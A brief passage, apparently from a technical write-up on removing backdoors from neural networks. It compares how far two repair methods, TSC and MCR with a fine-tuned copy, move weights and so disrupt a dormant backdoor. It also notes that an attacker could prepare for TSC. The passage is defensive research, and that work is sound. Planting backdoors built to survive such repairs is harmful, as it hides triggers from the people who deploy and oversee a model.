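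A repair that moves most weights by more than 0.004 in varied directions would therefore tend to scramble the errors. TSC probably moves the weights far enough, because it mixes each one with a weight from a different neuron. MCR with a lightly fine-tuned copy may not move them enough, since fine-tuning often changes the weights very little. But clean training doesn't directly penalize a dormant backdoor, and an attacker who expected TSC could try to prepare for its changes.
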